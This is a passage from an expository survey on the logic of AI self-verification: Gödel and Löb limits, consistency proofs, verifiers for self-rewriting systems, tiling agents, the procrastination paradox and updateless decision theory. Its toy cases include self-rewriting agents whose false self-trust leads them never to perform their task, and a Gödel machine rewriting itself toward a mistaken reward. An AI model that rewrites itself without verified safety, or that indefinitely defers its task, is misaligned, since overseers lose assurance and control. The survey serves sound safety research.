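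According to the other lemma, A never declares the program itself well-behaved. If it did, the program, given its own text and the record of that verdict, would have to output "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma without assuming that A is accurate, but the lemma needs that assumption. If A calls everything well-behaved, there is no contradiction, because the program then calls itself without end and has no output. This does not affect the theorem, which assumes accuracy anyway.

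Similar constructions extend the result to planning and to properties such as never entering a harmful state. In a version with a time limit, a program runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within T steps, then halts only if A answers no. If A answers no too quickly, the program halts in time and A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore use nearly all T steps or abstain, whereas a human who trusts A has a short proof that the program does not halt within the limit.

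The argument proves only that if A is accurate, the program halts. A capable A could derive that too. The human goes further than A only by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. For example, people who trusted the system that calls everything well-behaved would conclude that the three-step program halts, when it actually loops.

The result matters more when trust in a system rests on a proof made before it runs. Anyone who has proved A accurate can also prove that the program halts, but A can never give that answer. Adding that answer to A produces a different system, A′, and Panigrahy and Sharan point out that A′ has a troublesome program of its own. But A only has to answer "don't know" on a case built around A itself, and none of its beliefs becomes false or unreliable.

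The result depends heavily on the definition of "human-level", which a system fails if it leaves even one case unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases, and that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could allow all three properties together.

They loosen one definition themselves, requiring A to be calibrated rather than never wrong. If A answers "halts" with probability p greater than 0, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Their new program repeatedly runs A on its own code until the statistics show whether p is above or below one half. It loops forever if p is above one half and stops if p is below. If p is exactly one half, the statistics seldom point to either answer, so the program usually keeps running.

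| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Actual chance of halting | Range that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | above 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| above 0 but below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | below 0.75 |

A is miscalibrated in every row, so a calibrated A can never answer "halts", even though the program then halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, which is slightly too strong, because their definition would still let A answer "does not halt" with a probability of up to about 0.25.

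This notion of calibration is also stricter than the usual one, which concerns averages. A forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. A single awkward program would barely affect an average over many cases.

The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989) drew a much bolder conclusion from Gödel, that human minds are not machines. They argued that a person can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, while the machine cannot prove it. But the sentence is true only if the machine's theory is consistent. If the machine is supposed to match the person's own mathematical beliefs, the person would have to know exactly what those beliefs are and that they are consistent, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* suggests that people may lack this knowledge.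 Humans also have limits of the same form. Maria cannot truthfully assert "Maria will never assert this sentence", though her friends can. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from Lucas and Penrose and claim only that people who trust an accurate system can solve some case that it cannot.

### A trilemma for finite machines

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that these obstacles remain even if we consider only real computers, which are finite. According to its trilemma, no general verifier can at once be sound (it certifies only safe systems), complete (it certifies all safe systems) and tractable (it finishes in a practical amount of time).

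Checking a single finite system is PSPACE-hard if specifications can be as complex as the paper claims a self-improving AI requires. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. For all finite systems together, the obstacle is a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a computation as a grid of time steps and memory cells. For any program, a first-order sentence can state that the grid records a complete run ending in a halt, and this sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts. A program that listed all the sentences true in every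 finite structure could thus be used to list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

The trilemma is correct for a verifier that must handle every system and every specification, though Rice's theorem had already ruled out one that is both sound and complete for programs in general. The paper adds that a universal guarantee remains out of reach even if every system is finite. Practical verifiers give up completeness anyway. The trilemma does not rule out a proof about one chosen reasoner. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle certify any fixed finite system, and a hardness result describes how the required computation grows over an infinite family of cases, so it cannot show that a particular system is hard to verify.

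Some of the paper's supporting steps are wrong. It claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, the hardest specifications take at least exponential time to verify. That assumption rules out only polynomial time, so a procedure could still run in time between polynomial and exponential. The paper also places Peano arithmetic outside first-order logic, but it is a standard first-order theory. Neither mistake affects the trilemma.

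A more serious error concerns systems that rewrite themselves. The paper proves that, for certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. It then infers that no algorithm can decide this even for programs already known to be safe, and therefore that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The paper's own example refutes the inference. In it, "safe" means halting on every input, and each rewrite produces a program that never halts on inputs other than 0. The next rewrite therefore always makes a safe program unsafe, so an algorithm can decide the question for programs known to be safe by always answering no.

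A system can keep changing without losing its certificate. For example, if a program halts on every input and each rewrite adds 1 to all its outputs, the program changes forever, but every successor also halts on every input. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may no longer apply once designers limit the rewrites a system can make. Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for an agent that must itself prove each rewrite safe.

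## Which consistency proofs remain possible, and what are they worth?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, stated as a single sentence. Logicians have got round this by proving a theory's consistency from outside it, building theories too weak for the theorem to apply, and replacing that sentence with a different claim.

### Proofs from outside

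The simplest consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA) uses set theory and resembles the proof for the riverside reasoner. Set theory can define the collection of whole numbers, with addition and multiplication, and prove that every axiom of PA is true of it. By the same induction, every line of every derivation is true, so no line is "0 = 1". Artemov (2024) points out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that PA cannot express "true of the ordinary whole numbers" for all its sentences, so it cannot carry out this argument.

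Gerhard Gentzen found a proof in 1936 that assumes much less. It needs only elementary reasoning about strings of symbols and one principle about ordinals, which are numbers that continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, and a program can compute which of two notations stands for the larger ordinal.

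Gentzen's principle is that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ can go down forever. Suppose a sequence starts at ω·2 and drops to ω + 1,000,000. It can take at most a million steps from there to ω. The next term after ω must be a whole number, perhaps a billion, and then the sequence has at most a billion steps left. Nobody can say in advance how long the sequence will be, but it must end.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each derivation in Peano arithmetic (PA). He then gave a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA had such a derivation, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. Transfinite induction up to ε₀ rules that out, so PA is consistent.

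Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀ (Gadsby, 2025, *Properties of Selector Proofs*). PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀ itself, because it could then prove its own consistency.

Because neither theory contains the other, someone might reasonably trust Gentzen's theory more than PA, even though he justifies ordinary induction by assuming a longer induction, which seems harder to believe. He applies the longer induction only to properties that a program can check, whereas PA applies ordinary induction to sentences with any number of nested "for all"s and "there exists"s.

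Both results yield relative consistency proofs, which show that one theory is consistent if another is. If the outside theory proves that PA is consistent, it only needs to be consistent, not sound, for that theorem to be true. Suppose PA had a derivation of a contradiction. The outside theory could also prove, by a line-by-line check, that this derivation exists, and would therefore be inconsistent.

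### Adding consistency again and again

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a mathematician who believes PA is consistent can add that statement as an axiom. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the mathematician can add another axiom stating that the new theory is consistent. Alan Turing studied such progressions in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. In the notation of *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016), T⁰ is the starting theory and Tⁿ⁺¹ is Tⁿ plus the statement that Tⁿ is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and the process continues with ω + 1.

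Turing proved that if every number has a property P, and a program can check whether a given number has P, then some progression proves by stage ω + 1 that every number has P. It looks as if anyone could learn all truths of this form just by repeatedly accepting that a theory is consistent.

The theorem depends on how the axioms are described. A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and many programs produce the same list. Suppose a program lists the axioms of PA, but before listing the nth axiom, it checks whether the number n has property P and adds "0 = 1" to the list if n lacks P. If every number has P, this program lists exactly the axioms of PA. But the sentence "the theory whose axioms this program lists is consistent" implies that every number has P, because otherwise the list would include "0 = 1".

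Turing's proof uses a similar trick. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), the proof encodes the truth of the sentence in a non-standard description of PA, which becomes available at stage ω + 1. To know that the new axiom only asserts the consistency of PA, a mathematician would already have to know that every number has property P. Turing recognised this and wrote that his completeness theorem was "as usual" of no value.

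In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that every true sentence of arithmetic can be proved by repeatedly adding reflection principles, which state that whatever the previous theory proves is true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) notes that his proof also relies on non-standard definitions of the axioms. Without such definitions, each stage still proves more than the last, but someone has to accept each new axiom without a proof from the earlier ones.

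### Theories that cannot multiply

The computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories that could include a statement of their own consistency without becoming inconsistent. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) calls a system self-justifying if it is consistent and one of its theorems states that it is.

The first condition is easy to meet by adding the axiom "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". But adding it to PA makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.

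Willard found weaker theories that stay consistent when the axiom is added. They cannot prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product. They can still describe products using subtraction and division rounded down. For x and y greater than 0, "x times y is z" becomes "z/x = y and (z − 1)/x < y". For example, 12/3 is 4, and 11/3 rounds down to 3, which is less than 4, so 3 times 4 is 12. The theories can prove this, but they cannot prove that for every x and y some z meets both conditions.

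Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Doubling 2 a hundred times gives a number with 102 binary digits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with about 10³⁰. Gödel's argument uses code numbers for proofs about proofs, and these weak theories cannot prove that all the numbers the argument needs exist.

There is little room for theories that prove their own consistency. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, reports that a natural theory using ordinary rules such as modus ponens cannot do so if it proves even that adding 1 is total, meaning defined for every number. Some theories that prove addition total can prove their own consistency under semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by splitting up its negation until every branch contains a contradiction. Natural theories that also prove multiplication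 total cannot, even with tableaux. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) adds that the tableau exceptions disappear if the system takes "A or not A" as a logical axiom for every A instead of deriving it.

Willard argues that engineers can work within these restrictions. Tackling global warming, for example, doesn't require a short proof that 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exists, and his systems still prove counterparts of all PA's theorems of the form "every number has P". A more serious drawback is that nearly all of his systems lack modus ponens. Without that rule, a reasoner cannot simply prove a lemma and then use it in later proofs, as mathematicians and most reasoning programs do.

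Like any theory's proof of its own consistency, the axiom is no evidence that the theory is consistent. Willard agrees that it is less than a full proof and compares it to an "instinctive" faith. The evidence that his systems are consistent comes from proofs he carried out outside those systems.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A theory can also have a predicate for what an agent knows or believes. In 1963 Richard Montague proved that two natural principles about knowledge conflict:

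- If the agent knows φ, then φ is true.
- If the theory proves φ, then the agent knows φ.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know L. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L, and by the second principle the agent knows L, which is a contradiction.

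Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief has a similar problem, even if some beliefs may be false. His result concerns an agent that believes basic arithmetic and whatever follows from its beliefs, and that, whenever it believes something, also believes that it believes it. If the agent also believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" for every φ, it believes every statement. This is Löb's theorem with belief in place of provability.

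Logicians usually avoid these results by using languages that contain no sentence like L. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, objects that people can reason about such sentences and that advanced AI systems will be able to as well. If the language includes them, the standard logic of belief, KD45, is inconsistent. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and ⊥ for a contradiction:

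1. ¬B⊥, because KD45 assumes that beliefs are consistent.
2. B⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to line 1.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), because the agent believes every theorem.
4. B⊥, by Löb's theorem, which contradicts line 1.

Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb-safe if each of its operators either lacks one of the ingredients of Löb's theorem or does not have to be consistent. The two logics in the paper keep consistency but drop the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The stronger logic instead requires that if the agent believes φ, it does not also believe that it does not know φ. The drawback is that the agent can hold a belief without believing that it holds it.

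These logics avoid Löb's theorem but not Montague's, because Montague's argument does not use the principle that Ahrenbach removed. They keep both of Montague's principles for knowledge, so the contradiction returns if the agent can form the sentence L. The rules for belief avoid the contradiction because they do not require beliefs to be true, but the rules for knowledge need a further restriction.

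### Consistency one derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps PA at full strength but changes the statement it has to prove. The usual consistency sentence is "no number codes a proof of a contradiction". Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction", and so on. The series covers only ordinary numbers, while the single sentence also covers the extra "numbers" found in some models of PA, such as the models in which the valve opens.

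To prove a whole series of statements, Artemov uses what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program that takes any n and produces a proof in PA of the nth statement, together with one proof in PA that the program always succeeds. He argues that mathematicians already work this way. For example, to prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they show how to calculate the coefficients for any pair and then prove that the resulting equation holds.

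For consistency, the program receives a derivation D. Since D is finite, its sentences nest "for all" and "there exists" only up to some fixed depth. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed depth, though not for all its sentences at once. The program chooses a definition that covers D, then proves that every line of D is true by that definition and that "0 = 1" is false by it, so D does not contain "0 = 1". *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to set theory.

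The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Artemov with vindicating, "to some extent", David Hilbert's plan to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means. Chow (2019) was less impressed, replying in *Forward*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, that similar results about large fragments of PA were already well known.

Heck (2019) raised a more damaging objection in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. Heck considers the claim that, for every n, a theory proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in that theory. This claim holds whether or not the theory is consistent, and it is provable even for PA with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. A consistent theory can verify by calculation that any given n is not such a proof, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that statement.

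Artemov answered that he had not proposed this, and that his original paper had explicitly rejected the notion Heck described. Heck replied that the paper's proof was still only an informal argument for the same weak claim.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes a sham selector that works as Heck's argument suggests. If it receives a proof of a contradiction, it uses the contradiction to "prove" that there isn't one. To exclude such cases, Artemov requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that derivations are free of contradictions. He adds that the usual approach needs a similar judgement, because PA can prove Barkley Rosser's artificial consistency sentence, which logicians do not accept as expressing consistency.

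That is a fair reply about what should count as a consistency proof, but it means the formal part alone cannot distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. Any reassurance has to come from the informal argument, which uses PA's own axioms. Gadsby discusses a result that shows this limitation. A theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent", and T proves this trivially when W is T itself.

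Artemov claims his proof removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. An AI that already accepts PA's axioms can use the proof to rule out a contradiction in any derivation it is given. However, the AI often needs to infer φ from "PA proves φ" without seeing the derivation, and Grobner notes that selector proofs provide no general way to do that.

### Assertible instead of true

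In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Nik Weaver (2013) looks for a property weaker than truth that a system could prove about all its theorems. He calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and he adds a predicate for assertibility to a theory that contains PA. One new axiom scheme states that if A holds, then A is assertible. Another axiom states that if A and "A implies B" are both assertible, then B is assertible. A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.

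The system can now apply the riverside induction to itself, with "assertible" in place of "true". All its axioms are assertible and modus ponens preserves assertibility, so every line of every derivation is assertible. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible, although it cannot prove that it is consistent.

Weaver has to leave out the principle "if A is assertible, then A", because with it the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would lead to a contradiction much like Montague's. He also gives up "A or not A" for sentences about assertibility, because keeping it would make a contradiction assertible.

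Weaver proposes a rule that lets an AI act on what it proves: if A would permit an action, then "A is assertible" permits it too. The rule is risky because a consistent system can prove that a falsehood is assertible. Suppose the starting theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Weaver shows that the resulting system, although consistent, proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since everything follows from "0 = 1", the system also proves that every sentence is assertible, and the rule permits every action that any sentence could permit.

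Weaver's safeguard is a theorem that if the starting theory is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But someone has to prove from outside the system that the starting theory is sound, just as Willard had to prove from outside his systems that they were consistent.

### Does a stronger theory reassure anyone?

The proof in set theory shows that PA is consistent if set theory is, which was already clear because set theory contains PA. Anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt set theory, so this proof doesn't settle their doubt. Proving set theory consistent would require an even stronger theory. Artemov calls the result a "reflection tower", in which the set of principles people must trust grows without limit.

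However, the outside theory isn't always stronger. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen independently showed how to translate any proof in PA into one that never uses "A or not A" as a general law. A proof of a contradiction translates into another proof of a contradiction, so adding this law can't make a consistent arithmetic inconsistent. Someone who doubts the law can accept this argument without accepting any new principle.

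A consistency proof is also more useful for a new system than for PA, because some logics designed by experts have turned out to be inconsistent. Alonzo Church published one in 1932, and his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction in it three years later. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed it was inconsistent. Related type theories now underlie several proof assistants, including Lean.

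Suppose engineers think that a new reasoner has a 5 percent chance of being inconsistent, and set theory 0.1 percent. If they prove in set theory that the reasoner is consistent, and the proof is correct, the reasoner can be inconsistent only if set theory is. Its chance of inconsistency falls to at most 0.1 percent. The proof rules out every harmful combination of rules and axioms, including those nobody thought to test. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is a reason to trust it more than the new reasoner, even though it may be much stronger.

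This benefit shrinks if the AI reasons in set theory, because proving its whole theory consistent then requires a stronger theory. But engineers can still check the axioms they add. In 1938 Gödel showed that adding the axiom of choice to the other usual axioms of set theory cannot create a contradiction unless those axioms are already contradictory. A similar proof for an AI's added axioms would not resolve any doubts about set theory, but it would show that the additions introduce no new contradictions.

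## Can a reasoner that rewrites itself trust its next version?

An advance proof applies only to one set of rules, axioms and code. If someone adds affirming the consequent as a rule to the riverside reasoner, the old soundness proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the program now running. Engineers can redo the proof after each change, but a system that rewrites itself often, or in ways that people cannot follow, would have to produce the new proofs itself.

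One proof could cover a series of versions if each version has the desired property and installs only successors that also have it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research, Abram Demski says that a set of properties "tiles" if no version that has them will remove them when it rewrites itself. The metaphor is a floor on which the same tile repeats.

### Proving that a rewrite helps

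The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described, is a design for a program that may change any part of its own software once it has proved that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a numerical score such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. It then works as follows:

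1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite.
2. It tries to derive a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a certain time has higher expected utility than letting the present program continue.
3. If it succeeds in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the present program continues, it keeps searching for better rewrites. So if waiting would yield more utility than a mediocre rewrite, the target theorem for that rewrite is false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative. The machine doesn't have to calculate the utility of rewriting or of waiting. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that a rewrite that doubles a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install.

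Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true of the machine and its surroundings. If the axioms wrongly state that pressing a lever brings a reward, the machine could prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever, and it would earn nothing. Schmidhuber does acknowledge another limit, that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

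A new proof searcher affects every later rewrite. According to Schmidhuber, the proof of a target theorem already takes those rewrites into account, so the machine needs no separate proofs about them. But to find such a proof, the machine must reason about what will happen when its successor acts on proofs that have not yet been found.

### Where the proof needs reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only after proving, in a theory T, that the action meets a goal G.

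Imagine that the agent controls the sluice on the river, and that G is "the village does not flood". To keep things simple, suppose that leaving the sluice alone is always safe. The controller is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Installing the successor is itself an action, so the controller needs a proof in T that the successor will not flood the village. Let b stand for "the successor takes this action", where the action could be any that the successor is able to take. The obvious proof goes like this:

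| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | supposition |
| 2 | b → □(b → G) | the successor's code: it acts only on a proof in T |
| 3 | □(b → G) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(b → G) → (b → G) | reflection principle |
| 5 | b → G | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | G | lines 1 and 5 |

Everything except line 4 is routine. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 only if it already proves b → G. The controller would therefore need its own proof for every action the successor might take, and with all those proofs it would have little use for a successor. This fails the requirement that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the "Vingean Principle" in *Understanding Trust*.

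The obstacle arises only for proofs that the controller has not seen. Once the controller has found a proof of b → G for one of its own actions, b → G is a theorem and line 4 is unnecessary. The obstacle also doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. If T is sound, the successor will never flood the village. Engineers who believe that T is sound can work this out, but the controller can't derive it.

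### A descending chain of theories

Line 4 becomes available if the successor uses a weaker theory than the controller. Feferman's progression supplies suitable theories. It starts with PA as T₀, and each later theory adds the reflection principle for the one before it. A controller that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ contains line 4 for proofs in T₄. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five rewrites the system reaches T₀ and can't approve any more successors. Each version can also prove less than the one before, although the rewrites are meant to improve the system.

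Herreshoff found a chain that never ends. The numbering now runs upwards, and Tₙ is roughly PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". If set theory is consistent, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n codes no such proof. This gives it the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁, so every version can approve the next.

The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that set theory is inconsistent, and hence that some number breaks the chain. If the theories did not prove this, then each of them, with the consistency of set theory added as an axiom, could prove that the next theory is also consistent with that axiom. An argument from Löb's theorem turns this into a contradiction. If set theory is in fact consistent, no number breaks the chain, and the theories are consistent but unsound, like PA with the added axiom "PA is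 inconsistent".

### The button that nobody presses

A false belief of this kind can keep an agent from ever doing its job. Suppose the goal is for some version of the agent to press a button, no matter which day. Each day, the current version either presses it or leaves the task to the next version. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will act only if it has proved that its action leads to a press, and that anything tomorrow's version proves is true. It concludes that leaving the task to tomorrow's version meets the goal, so the rule allows it. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

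This is the procrastination paradox. The forum post *Vingean Reflection* says that agents using Herreshoff's chain fall into it directly because they trust themselves, and that their false belief about set theory makes the mistake possible. Each version can prove that the chain breaks at some version that has no trusted successor and must press the button itself. But the break, like the opening of the valve, comes at a step numbered by one of the extra "numbers" that exist only in nonstandard models of arithmetic, so it never comes on a real day.

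A deadline would remove the paradox, because the last version before it could not leave the task to a successor. Without a deadline, an agent with unlimited trust in its successors reaches a false conclusion. Löb's theorem makes such agents harder to design, but some of the reasoning it blocks is unsound.

### One proof for every level

Another repair in the 2013 draft, parametric polymorphism, came from Benja Fallenstein. Each proof must work at every level t, with t left as a variable. The agent therefore no longer has a fixed place in a chain of theories, and every version must meet the same requirement.

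In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). HOL allows statements about all properties and functions as well as about all objects. They began with an existing formal description of HOL inside HOL, and a proof that whatever this inner copy proves is true in all its models. They then wrote a program that builds a model in which each inner statement means the same as the corresponding outer one. If the inner copy proves φ, then φ is true in that model, so φ holds in the outer logic.

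By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL can't provide this reflection principle without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by merging a smaller number of smaller sets. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that such a cardinal exists. Proofs in the inner copy of HOL can't use this assumption, so the reflection principle works only once.

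To use it repeatedly, they count cardinals. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install updates, including updates to the update mechanism. "Safe t v" means that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Before installing v, the system demands a proof that, for every t, the existence of t inaccessible cardinals of increasing size implies Safe t v. To show that the initial system is safe through three updates, one can argue as follows:

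1. Engineers verify the initial system apart from its update mechanism.
2. Any first update v comes with the required proof, which covers t = 2 among other values.
3. Assume that three such cardinals exist. The reflection principle uses up one of them, and with the other two the proof yields Safe 2 v.
4. The initial system behaves safely until the first update, and the first update is safe through two more. So the initial system is safe through three.

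The proof for v can apply the same argument to v's own successors. Each update uses one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover, so the requirement stays the same. Covering any number of updates takes an unlimited supply of inaccessible cardinals, which Fallenstein and Kumar obtain by assuming a much larger one, called a Mahlo cardinal.

*Vingean Reflection* lists polymorphism among the repairs that avoid the procrastination paradox. If "Safe t v" in the operating system is replaced with "v or a later version presses the button within t updates", polymorphism avoids the paradox because the required proof must cover t = 0, when no updates are left and v has to press the button itself.

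The mathematics works, but people have to accept the large cardinals without proof. Fallenstein and Kumar built the automation that proves the reflection principles, but not the operating system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory, mainly with HOL statements that contain type variables. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy models of agents next.

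### Trust outside the logic

People rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound, and an AI could perhaps do the same. Its designers would give it a belief in its own soundness that is not a theorem of T. Whether this works depends on where they put the belief.

Engineers can build trust in successors into the program itself. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, not what a program can do, so a program can install every successor whose proof checker is identical to its own. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system of this simpler kind. It requires a proof that an update is safe up to the next replacement, and it checks that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. Engineers then have to establish once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that its logic is sound. The drawback is that the system can never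 improve the checker or the replacement mechanism. A reader who commented on *Seeking Collaborators* would accept a fixed top level like this, because the AI beneath it could still become very powerful and proofs about it might be easier. The limitation seems worth accepting wherever the fixed part is small and works well enough.

Alternatively, the designers can add a rule to T that infers φ from □φ. If □ refers to proofs in T without the new rule, and T is sound, the rule is harmless because anything it yields was already a theorem. But it doesn't help the sluice controller, because it applies only to statements the system has proved without suppositions, and line 3 of the controller's argument depends on the supposition in line 1.

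If □ instead refers to proofs in the enlarged system, the rule is disastrous. For any sentence ψ whatever, the system proves:

1. □□ψ → □ψ, because a proof of □ψ becomes a proof of ψ when the new rule adds one more line.
2. □ψ, from line 1 by Löb's theorem.
3. ψ, from line 2 by the new rule.

Fallenstein and Kumar mention a reflection rule for the proof assistant Nuprl that avoids this by giving each use of the rule a level. A use at one level may rely only on proofs that use the rule at lower levels, so the levels again form a descending chain.

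Adding the belief to the agent's theory as an axiom moves the agent only one step up that chain. It can then approve successors that reason in T, but not ones that reason in its own enlarged theory. Weaver's assertibility predicate and Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics instead weaken the belief. So an agent can act on trust in a fixed checker, but once it reasons from that trust, the new belief becomes another part of its reasoning that it cannot justify.

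### Expected utility instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this to ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to rewrite itself.

Many agents would want to rewrite themselves. Suppose that a perfect predictor is about to toss a fair coin. On heads, it will ask the agent for $10. On tails, it will pay the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, though, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to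 before learning anything. A UDT agent pays the $10, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this case.

One version of UDT chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, there is a short proof that this version gains nothing by rewriting itself, since for any plan that includes a self-rewrite, another plan produces the same behaviour without one. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses all its responses at once never has to trust a later self.

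The original version of UDT chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Say the agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself. The main theorem therefore needs several assumptions:

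- A self-rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further rewrite.
- Rewriting oneself to take a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite oneself and taking that action anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as the best combination of present and later actions.
- The agent is certain that its later choice will also be best in combination with its best present action.
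- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT, though it need not know which actions UDT will recommend.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers rewriting itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged, though it may be indifferent between the two.

The third assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax, serves much of the purpose that the reflection principle served in line 4. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. The theorem also relies on a probability distribution that can assign probabilities to statements about itself. They call all their results sketches and leave this distribution to future work based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted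 them.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, a rewrite can look better than leaving things alone by at most ε. Under further assumptions about learning, the average error shrinks towards zero over time. Large errors can still occur at ever rarer moments, though, and a single permanent rewrite at such a moment could cause harm. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

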